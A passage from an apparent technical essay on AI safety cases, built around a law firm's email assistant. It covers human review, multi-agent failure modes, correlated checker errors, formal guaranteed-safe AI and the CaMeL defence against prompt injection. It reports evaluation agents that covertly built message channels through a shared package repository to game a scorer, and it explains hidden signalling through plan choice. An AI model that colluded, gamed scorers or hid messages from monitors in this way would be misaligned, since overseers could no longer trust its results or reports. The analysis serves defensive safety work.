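| Worst case | The lawyer may approve any draft | 0 | 10 | Other safeguards have to do all the work |

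A fixed rule is easy to write and to use in a proof. The FAA used one when it wrote in its guidance that the pilot "will take immediate action". Such a rule is reasonable if software enforces it. For example, the firm could disable the send button until the lawyer has opened the attachment, but this would not show that she understood what she saw.

Stating a probability is more honest, but a figure borrowed from another study is nearly useless. The catch rates in the experiments above run from about 5%, for Anthropic's testers late in a session, to 76%, for Hossain and colleagues' best interface, so the firm should expect anywhere from 2.4 to 9.5 leaks. It could get a narrower estimate by planting 100 bad drafts among the real ones. If the lawyers caught 40, the 95% confidence interval would be about 31% to 50%, which is the range in the table. The planted drafts have to include the distractions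 of a real attack. They would also change the lawyers' behaviour, probably for the better, because lawyers who expect tests have a reason to keep reading. If the firm stopped planting drafts, the measured range would no longer apply.

Assuming the worst case requires no data about people. The assumption covers a lawyer who is tired, bribed or persuaded, and it still holds if her habits change. The firm then has to prevent the leak in some other way, perhaps by blocking every confidential attachment and making lawyers send such files themselves, which makes the assistant less useful. The firm also needs a correct list of what each person can do. If an administrator can switch off the filter, the worst case includes that, and the firm may have to require two people to make that change.

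For some roles, assuming the worst possible human behavior is too strict to be usable. A pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground, so no manufacturer could certify an aircraft on the assumption that pilots might do anything the controls allow. Engineers who try to prove that a system is safe around people face the same problem. A sensible compromise is to assume the worst case wherever one approval could cause severe harm and the system can work without the person's authority, and to use measured ranges of human behavior elsewhere.

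### Why keep human review?

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those 116. Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, which could be an argument for dropping human approval. If people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A safety case should therefore not multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

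However, the experiment tested people on approving a stream of small commands, the task they do worst. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it shows them but 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

A user also has information that a classifier lacks. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history, and the person who wrote the instruction knows what it meant. Human review also supplied some of the 52 cases, which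 were available only because an employee had refused the action at the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People can also step in when automation fails. Someone at OpenAI stopped the September run by hand after the automatic stop failed, and the captain on the earlier Lion Air flight found the right switches despite the confusing alerts. Neither response was quick or certain enough for a safety case to rely on it alone.

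The firm can keep its lawyers' review without depending on it to prevent the worst outcomes. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that blocks an action when its recorded history is incomplete or conflicts with the user's restrictions. For one agent, the gate cut the share of unsafe effects that happened from 43.3% to 5.0%, with no human decision. With a similar gate on attachments, the firm could claim protection against leaks even if a lawyer approves every draft, as long as she cannot override the gate.

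## What do other AI systems add to the environment?

The law firm's safety case has so far dealt with one assistant, the lawyers who use it and the people who might attack it. But the firm may run ten copies of the assistant at once, use a different model to check their drafts, and correspond with opponents who have their own AI agents. The supplier may also train its next model on what this one has written. For each copy of the assistant, all of these systems are part of the environment. The table gives examples of what the safety case would have to state about each.

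| Situation | Communication | Shared memory | Shared resources | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the assistant | No copy can send another a message, even through a file or program they all use | No copy can read another's notes | All use one document store and one supplier account | No copy gains from helping another |
| The assistant and a different model that checks its drafts | The checker sees the draft and attachment, but not the assistant's explanation | Neither can edit the other's instructions or logs | Both rely on the same register of confidential files | The checker's training did not reward it for approving drafts |
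| An opponent's agent | It can send any email, at any hour | It remembers every earlier reply | It may run on the same supplier's model | It may be after the firm's files |
| The supplier's next model | This model's transcripts may become training data for the next | The next model may learn from them how the filter works | Both models may share training data and software | This model did not select or grade the data to suit goals of its own |

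The firm can check most of the first two rows because it controls the accounts and settings. It can't inspect an opponent's agent, so it should assume the worst about that agent, as it might about a lawyer who could approve any draft. Only the supplier can check the last row. The situations also overlap, since an opponent may rent the same model as the firm, which makes the opponent's agent a copy of the firm's own.

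### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

The assumption that copies can't communicate was false in the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

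Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all installed software from the same package repository, which did not isolate its users' activity. Some agents noticed what others had fetched. One began leaving messages in the repository, which required only permission to install packages, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in.

Isolation between agents is a form of noninterference, meaning that nothing one agent does can change what another observes. Whether agents are isolated depends on what counts as an observation, as with the program that revealed a secret through its timing. Separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents here, because the agents could also observe the repository. A safety case that claims isolation should therefore list every service that two agents can both reach, including those that only deliver software.

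Many of the agents also had a reason to help each other, which a developer might not expect when each agent has its own task and its own score. Their tasks were impossible, so they had a common interest in finding a general way to fool the automated scorer. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to get information for the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR traced work by 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to it. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but METR did not have the scope to investigate.

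METR's account is limited because three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which reviewed transcripts including those of its own copies. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it. The message count is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' reasoning, since it comes from a stored copy of the message board. Several researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes similar reports about other companies' agents. Engadget reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI again found in later tests that agents it had separated could communicate.

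A developer can test for such channels by giving one agent a random ten-digit number and rewarding another for reporting it. A correct report shows that a channel exists, but a failure shows only that these two agents did not find one in the time allowed.

### Why safe agents can be unsafe together

Suppose the law firm adds two more agents. A research agent can read every client file but can't send email, and a scheduling agent can send email but can't open client files. Both pass every test for leaks, because neither can leak a file by itself. An administrator then gives both access to the firm's calendar. The research agent puts a summary of a confidential file into a meeting entry, and the scheduling agent sends the entry to everyone invited, including the other side's lawyers.

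With *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the two agents, *E* for the rest of the environment and Φ for "no confidential information leaves the firm", the tests supported

$$S_1 \parallel E \models \Phi \quad \text{and} \quad S_2 \parallel E \models \Phi,$$

whereas the firm needed

$$S_1 \parallel S_2 \parallel E \models \Phi.$$

In the combined system, the research agent's surroundings are *S*₂ and *E* together, which can email whatever appears in the calendar, as *E* alone could not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that tests of single agents can't predict hazards such as collusion, cascading failures and leaks between agents. That is true when the agent is tested alone, but the firm could have tested the research agent in surroundings that forward everything it writes to an outsider. It would then have found this leak before it bought the scheduling agent.

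The most widely used classification of such failures, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three modes by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions, as when two copies of the assistant offer a client different dates. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than one they could have agreed on. For example, two firms' agents might each refuse to concede anything and run up costs in a dispute that both clients wanted to settle. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. A checker that helps the assistant get bad drafts through would be a similar failure, because the firm relies on the two models not cooperating.

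Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, where a small change in a few agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
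- difficulty in making credible commitments or establishing trust
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that no member has
- security weaknesses that arise only when there are many agents

They don't claim that the list is complete or that its items never overlap. Reviewers can still use each factor to look for an assumption that the author may have left out. Seeing feedback loops on the list, for example, might prompt the firm to ask what happens when its assistant and a client's automatic reply keep answering each other until they reach the daily limit of 500 emails.

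Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with models that drove simulated cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which require them to move left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The two specialised models, driving together, failed in 31 of 40. Each convention works when everyone follows it, so testing each model among drivers who follow the same convention might not have revealed the problem. The experiment is small and uses a model that is several generations old. A current model might adapt to the other car's behaviour if it had time.

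Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, but they warn that greater ability could worsen conflict and collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that shared standards and error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion occur because the agents gain from them. In a safety case, evidence that agents communicate well therefore supports a claim that miscoordination is unlikely, but may weaken a claim that they won't collude.

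### When two guarantees depend on each other

The rule for chaining components does not cover agents that rely on each other. Suppose the assistant never removes a label as long as the checker never wrongly clears a file, and the checker never wrongly clears a file as long as the assistant never removes a label. With *G*₁ for the assistant's promise and *G*₂ for the checker's, the firm has

$$\langle G_2 \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad \langle G_1 \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle.$$

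These two statements alone do not prove that either promise holds. In a run where both agents misbehave, both assumptions are false, so neither statement is violated.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when such circular reasoning works. One process repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and another copies *c* into *d*. Both values start at 0. The first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Circular reasoning correctly concludes that both values stay at 0. But the first process also guarantees that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* does, and the second again guarantees the reverse. Here the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that both values eventually become 1, although neither ever changes.

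The argument is sound under two conditions:

1. Each promise is what logicians call a safety property, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment. "Never removes a label" qualifies. "Eventually reports a fault" does not, because however long the agent has been silent, it might still report the fault later.
2. Each agent keeps its promise for at least one step longer than the other agent does. If the checker has kept its promise through step *n*, the assistant keeps its own through step *n* + 1, and vice versa. At the first step, both keep their promises unconditionally.

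The proof goes step by step. Both promises hold at step 1. If both hold through step *n*, the second condition implies that both hold through step *n* + 1, so neither agent can be the first to break its promise. The extra step is essential because, as the earlier paper *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out, if each agent only has to keep its promise for as long as the other does, both may break their promises at the same moment. A proof that uses this weaker condition must also show that no single step can break both.

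A realistic version of the example with the value 1 can arise in monitoring. Suppose two agents watch the same system, and each promises to raise an alarm once the other has. Both may stay silent forever. Adding a ten-minute deadline turns each promise into a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite time. The deadline doesn't make these agents safe, but it exposes the problem. Until the tenth minute, neither agent has broken its promise, so the second condition requires each to raise the alarm by then even if the other has stayed silent. Agents that wait for each other don't meet this condition, so the proof fails.

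In 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem only to toy examples. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) add that several rules for reasoning about components are incomplete, which means that some true properties can't be proved with them. A bigger obstacle for AI agents is that nobody can prove that a language model will keep a promise at every step. A developer might instead estimate the chance that each agent breaks its promise at a given step when both have kept their promises so far. If these chances are at most *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, then over *T* steps

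$$P(\text{either promise is broken}) \le T(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2).$$

With a chance of one in a million for each agent and 125,000 emails a year, this bound is 25%, which is too high for most purposes. It also covers only the first broken promise, because the estimates for each agent apply only while its partner behaves. The firm should therefore also test each agent with a partner that deliberately misbehaves.

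### Checks that miss the same faults

A developer who doesn't trust one check often adds another. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of bad drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of bad drafts.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as an unusual file format that neither can read. This cause makes both checks miss 0.1% of bad drafts. Each check misses another 0.9% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%, of the time. With *p* for the miss rate and *c* for the share of misses with a common cause, the total is approximately

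$$cp + \big((1-c)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,$$

or about 0.11%. That is eleven times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third check with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 0.10%, although three independent checks would miss just 0.0001%.

Checks that use AI models seem to share far more than a tenth of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because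 it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect with recent models. Each model judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted label. They then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as a group of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*:

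$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The table shows the results for 400 pairs of answers. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
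| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The fact that a checker comes from another supplier is therefore weak evidence that it will catch what the assistant misses. Adding the small models doubled the independent information, but the larger group voted less accurately than the three strongest models alone. On 300 pairs from a dataset made for safety training, those three were only 71% accurate, and their errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.60.

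If two checks have the same miss rate *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The example in which a tenth of the misses had a common cause corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. At a correlation of 0.56, two checks that each miss 1% would together miss about 0.56%, so the second would catch less than half of the faults the first missed. This is only a rough guide to the law firm's risk, because the judges were comparing answers rather than looking for leaks, and correlations may differ for rare faults. The researchers could not determine why the stronger models shared more errors.

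With three or more checks, even accurate correlations between pairs don't reveal how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checks each miss half of all faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent checks would. Both of the following cases fit these figures. In the first, every fault gets past either exactly two checks or none, with the four possible patterns equally likely, so no fault gets past all three. In the second, every fault gets past either exactly one check or all three, again with the four possible patterns equally likely, so a quarter of faults get past all three.

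Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this gap in real data from 67 models from 21 providers. All the models were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while an estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing between the models' answers could have solved those problems. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and an error in the answer key would also count as a shared failure. Even so, a safety case that relies on several checks should report how often all of them missed the same planted fault.

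Different models can still be worth combining. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote several versions of a program, and a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently, and the gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined. The paper recommends measuring the dependence between models again whenever one of them changes. Until someone has measured it, a cautious author should follow *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which treats the correlation as potentially high when checkers share a model family, a prompt or a set of reference documents.

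### Models trained on earlier models

A new model may share weaknesses with an older one that developers used to make it, for example through distillation, in which they train one model to imitate another's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit which found that distillation and shared training data link the behaviour of models from different families. In the same audit, judges with stronger links to the model they were judging tended to approve too much. If the law firm's checker learned from the assistant's outputs, it may have learned to accept the assistant's mistakes.

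The problem is more serious if the earlier model may have been scheming, because it could influence its successor through the examples it wrote, the answers it graded or the training software it worked on, even if the two never run at the same time. A developer's safety case should therefore state which models did each of these jobs and how people checked their work. METR's investigation did not cover whether the research model from the July incident would have produced training data for later models. A safety case for any later OpenAI model would need to cover this, because transcripts of agents coordinating to deceive a scorer could teach a successor to do the same.

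The law firm can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can plant bad drafts after each update and count how many get past both the assistant's own safeguards and the checker.

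## Can a proof cover a world with people and other AI systems in it?

A planted draft tests the law firm's safeguards under one set of conditions, whereas a proof can cover conditions nobody has tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants. One reason is that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The paper proposes that developers prove such systems safe in a mathematical description of the world, which would often have to include people and other AI systems.

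### A guarantee relative to a world model

Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that others can check. The world model plays the role of *E* in *S* ∥ *E* ⊨ Φ, but it can include probabilities. With *W* for the world model, a typical guarantee is

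$$P_W(\text{the system violates } \Phi) \le \delta,$$

where *δ* is the highest risk that society is willing to accept. The subscript means that the verifier calculates this probability inside *W*. If *W* is wrong about the world, the real probability may be quite different. Dalrymple and colleagues also require *W* to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and no verifier can confirm that it does.

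An AI system can propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program, called a gatekeeper, checks the proof before the plan takes effect. The gatekeeper doesn't have to examine the system's weights. It rejects the plan if the proof is faulty, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof.

A scheming system could still pass on a hidden message by choosing among correct plans. If 1,000 schedules for a power station all meet the specification, the choice can carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). Supporters of the proposal would therefore like a proof that the solution is unique, which would leave the system only one bit: whether to answer or decline. A proof of uniqueness won't work for the law firm, because an email has many acceptable replies.

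Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, someone has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification has to hold in every possible world. A developer can mix levels, with a strict model for a sensor and a looser one for the people near it.

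### Models that allow more than the world does

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to predict people accurately. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and simple enough to inspect. They would instead use nondeterminism, which means that the model contains a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks them all. If 𝒲 is the resulting set of world models, the guarantee becomes

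$$\max_{W \in \mathcal{W}} P_W(\text{the system violates } \Phi) \le \delta.$$

The law firm's world model could allow up to 500 emails a day, containing any text. A proof would then cover emails that an attacker wrote to deceive the assistant, and the firm would not have to estimate how common they are. The firm has years of records on mail server failures, so it could use a probability for those.

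This is the over-approximation that engineers use in ordinary verification. Supporters stress that such a model must be sound, meaning that it includes everything the world can do, but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly place a machine's temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. That is an advantage, but a prover can't show that the limit is correct for the actual machine. It can at most derive the limit from a more detailed model, which somebody then has to compare with measurements.

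Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, given that it has been right so far. A system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the law firm's model is wrong about one email in a million, it has only about an 88% chance of handling a year's 125,000 emails without an error. To raise that chance to 99.9%, the model could be wrong about no more than one email in 125 million, and the firm has no way to gather evidence for an error rate that low. The rate would also have to hold while attackers look for emails that the model gets wrong.

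Some supporters suggest proving safety for a short period and then verifying the system again. This does not by itself reduce the total risk. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the bound for 100 steps is 99%. For 100 such periods in a row it is 37%, the same as for one period of 10,000 steps. Short periods help only if the developer can discover between them that the model has gone wrong.

### Variables that nobody listed

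Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry described the difficulty of modelling an AI system's environment before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. In the emergency brake example, part of the difficulty is deciding how much freedom to give the other cars. Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where good data exist and nondeterminism elsewhere.

Missing variables are a harder problem. A car's sensors give it a partial and noisy picture of its surroundings, and its designers don't know every variable that matters. Over-approximation can't solve this, because it only widens the range of values allowed for variables already in the model. The proofs that Spectre undermined left out the processor cache. A model of OpenAI's isolated agents made before July 2026 would probably have left out what the agents could learn from a shared package repository.

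Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry say that hand-written models of people don't capture how much human behaviour varies, while models learned from data depend on which features the designers chose and how good the data are. They suggest that experts design the form of the model, that experiments such as driving simulations fill in the details, and that the system keeps updating the model during use. Dalrymple and colleagues show why updating matters with the example of an automated car whose record of a million safe miles becomes less relevant if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around automated cars.

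Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also propose working backwards from the system to calculate what it needs from its environment. In the notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩, a tool would look for the weakest assumption *A* that makes the triple true. Taken literally, the weakest assumption is that nothing happens that makes the system fail, which is useless as a warning. They therefore want *A* to be something the system can monitor while it runs, such as "the car ahead is at least 30 metres away", so that it can react when *A* becomes false. By 2022, researchers had extracted assumptions of this kind only in simple cases.

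### Has the hard question only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a developer who relies on a world model still has to convince others that it matches the real world. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He thinks researchers would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. He also points out that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The gatekeeper design avoids this size problem, but the developer would still have to show that the world model matches the real world.

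Other critics raise practical difficulties. NASA's engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which also depended on a parachute and the terrain. Even a correct model needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body in enough detail to predict what a new virus would do to it. Customers also can't tell whether a proof is about the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann accepts this last point in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the British research programme she directs. One of the open problems she lists is how to give people who receive a proof good reason to believe it is about the system in question.

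Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the main objection, replying that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but a weaker one for writing them in formal mathematics. The law firm's table of attackers also made its assumptions explicit, and took much less work. Formal models do have another benefit, because a checker rejects an argument with a missing step. This would have exposed the gap between the two WPA2 proofs. To know what to formalise, though, the firm would still need to start with the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

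They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a hostile system needs accurate predictions only about the plan it chooses, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. Even if an AI system has an accurate model of the world, people may not be able to inspect it.

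The dispute over DNA synthesis machines is partly about what the proof should claim. One proposal would require a proof that each machine can't make dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A supporter replied that the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing outside a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that, since it is a property of a program that compares sequences. But the board would then have to support the claim that nothing on the list is dangerous with ordinary scientific evidence.

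Supporters also plan for the world model to be wrong. A monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller would take over if they didn't match. The developer then only has to prove that the backup can recover from any state the main controller gets into. This suits a power grid, where operators can reduce the load on a line before it overheats. It doesn't help at the law firm once a file has been emailed, because a backup controller can't get it back.

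### A narrow property of software

*Safeguarded AI* (2026) is a call for cybersecurity proposals from the programme of the same name at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It includes an example that suits proof well, a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to most servers. The adversary is anyone who can send arbitrary bytes to the server but has not logged in. The aim is to prove that no sequence of bytes gives that person access or puts the program into an undefined state.

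The world model here can allow any bytes to arrive in any order. It therefore covers every human attacker and AI agent that uses this connection, however skilled, and nobody has to predict what they will do. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who steals an administrator's password, because the server would correctly let that person in.

ARIA explicitly excludes social engineering (tricking people), wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from the attacks that proofs should stop. It estimates that the attacks it includes cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. If that is right, even perfect proofs of this kind would not stop the attacks that cause the other 60–70%.

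The law firm could aim to prove a similar theorem, that the gate checking outgoing emails never sends an attachment that matches a file in the register of confidential documents. The theorem would hold whatever the incoming emails contained, whatever the lawyers approved and whatever the assistant or an opponent's agent tried, as long as every outgoing email passed through the gate and none of these could change the gate. But the assistant could still type the contents of a confidential file into the body of its reply. To rule that out, the specification would need a formal definition of when text reveals confidential information, and no one knows how to write one.

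### A chatbot that does not harm its users

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never harms its users. A user asks how many painkillers are safe to take. The right answer depends on the user's health, what they have already taken today and whether they will follow the advice, so the world model has to include all of this. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give harmful chatbot advice as an example of a property that is hard to specify, and add that people disagree about what counts as harm.

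The developer could over-approximate the user by allowing any reaction to any reply. But every reply, including a refusal, is then followed by harm in some run, so the verifier would reject every chatbot. If the developer instead excludes harmful reactions, the proof succeeds only because it assumes its conclusion. The remaining option is to estimate how likely each reaction is, which requires data about people whose habits change as they use the chatbot.

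Changing the specification doesn't help much. The developer could try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. The developer could instead use a classifier to score each reply for harm and a gate to withhold replies with high scores. Proving that the gate does this is easy because the gate is a few lines of code, but the claim that low-scoring replies are harmless still has to rest on tests. That claim becomes less reliable if the developer trains the chatbot to get low scores, because the chatbot may learn to produce harmful replies that the classifier misses.

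The two sides largely agree about this example, since prominent supporters accept that guaranteed safe AI is a poor approach to building safe chatbots. The two sides disagree mainly about areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where supporters are more optimistic.

### Safeguarded AI by late 2026

The programme began with a much broader aim than secure software. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023), its first director, wrote that people would eventually build models of both the physical and the social conditions for human flourishing. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

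ARIA then cancelled a machine-learning project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the abilities the project was meant to develop. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

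By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It describes the projects' aims but doesn't give the size of any system they have verified. The call for proposals set the end of November 2027 as the finishing date.

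The clearest demonstrations came from an older programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which a manned helicopter and other vehicles with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by a red team. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and the effort has usually grown faster than the size of the program.

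ARIA hopes AI will reduce the effort that proofs require, and cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These results are good evidence that AI can search for proofs, and newer models may do better. They don't show that AI can write the right specification or describe an environment correctly, because the benchmark supplied the specifications. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, which is close to the critics' point.

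ARIA designed the cybersecurity projects with that concern in mind. Applicants must state their threat model, their assumptions and every component they trust without proof. Each eight-week cycle includes a week in which an independent red team attacks the verified system after watching its development. ARIA says it does this because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real attack and a trusted component may fail in use.

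Work on systems that involve people is at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is developing applications with industrial partners. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define languages for writing sound world models and specifications. ARIA (2026) sought proposals in a separate programme, Scaling Trust, for basic research to turn "empirical security into provable guarantees" for AI agents that deal with one another. In March 2026, ARIA was therefore still treating such guarantees as something to be discovered.

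### Claims that proofs can support now

The table applies this evidence to claims that a developer might make about an AI system in use.

| Claim | Can a proof support it? | What the developer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A small program around the model, such as a gate or an operating-system kernel, does only what its specification allows | Yes, though it has been expensive | The hardware works, the settings are correct and nothing bypasses the program |
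| Code written by the model meets a formal specification | Often, for small tasks | The specification describes what the user wants |
| A controller keeps a robot from colliding with things | Yes, relative to a model of the robot and its surroundings | The model includes everything that can get in the robot's way |
| A large language model never produces harmful text | No | |
| A group of AI agents never causes harm together | Only for specified actions that verified software can block | The agents have no other way to cause the harm |

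A safety case can use a proof for one of the narrower claims and other evidence for the rest. At the law firm, a proof about the gate could replace thousands of test emails with attachments. The firm would still need tests for confidential text in the body of a reply, and someone would have to keep the register complete.

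## What does a full list of assumptions look like, and who keeps it true?

The law firm can prove a narrow claim about the gate that checks attachments, but most of its safety case still depends on assumptions. Suppose it now gives each lawyer a more capable assistant, which reads her email and, at her request, sends messages and edits her calendar. One lawyer types: "Find the time Ms Park proposed in her last email, put the meeting in my calendar and confirm it with her." To do this, the assistant has to read an outsider's email, which could contain a prompt injection. The firm therefore builds the assistant on CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). CaMeL offers an unusually strong guarantee, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the lawyers, the software and the other systems the assistant deals with.

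### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, no known method reliably makes a model follow its user's request while ignoring orders in an email that it also reads. CaMeL avoids the problem by using two models and some ordinary software. It handles the lawyer's request as follows:

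1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch Ms Park's last email, extract the proposed time and her address, create the calendar entry, send the confirmation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer becomes the value of a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
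4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the firm's policies.

The last step is needed because a hostile email could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Ms Park's. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without this check. In his example policy, the assistant sends messages freely to known, trusted addresses and asks the user about any others.

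Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee formally. Let *u* be the trusted information, meaning the request and the tool descriptions, and *d* the untrusted data, such as emails. Their definition amounts to

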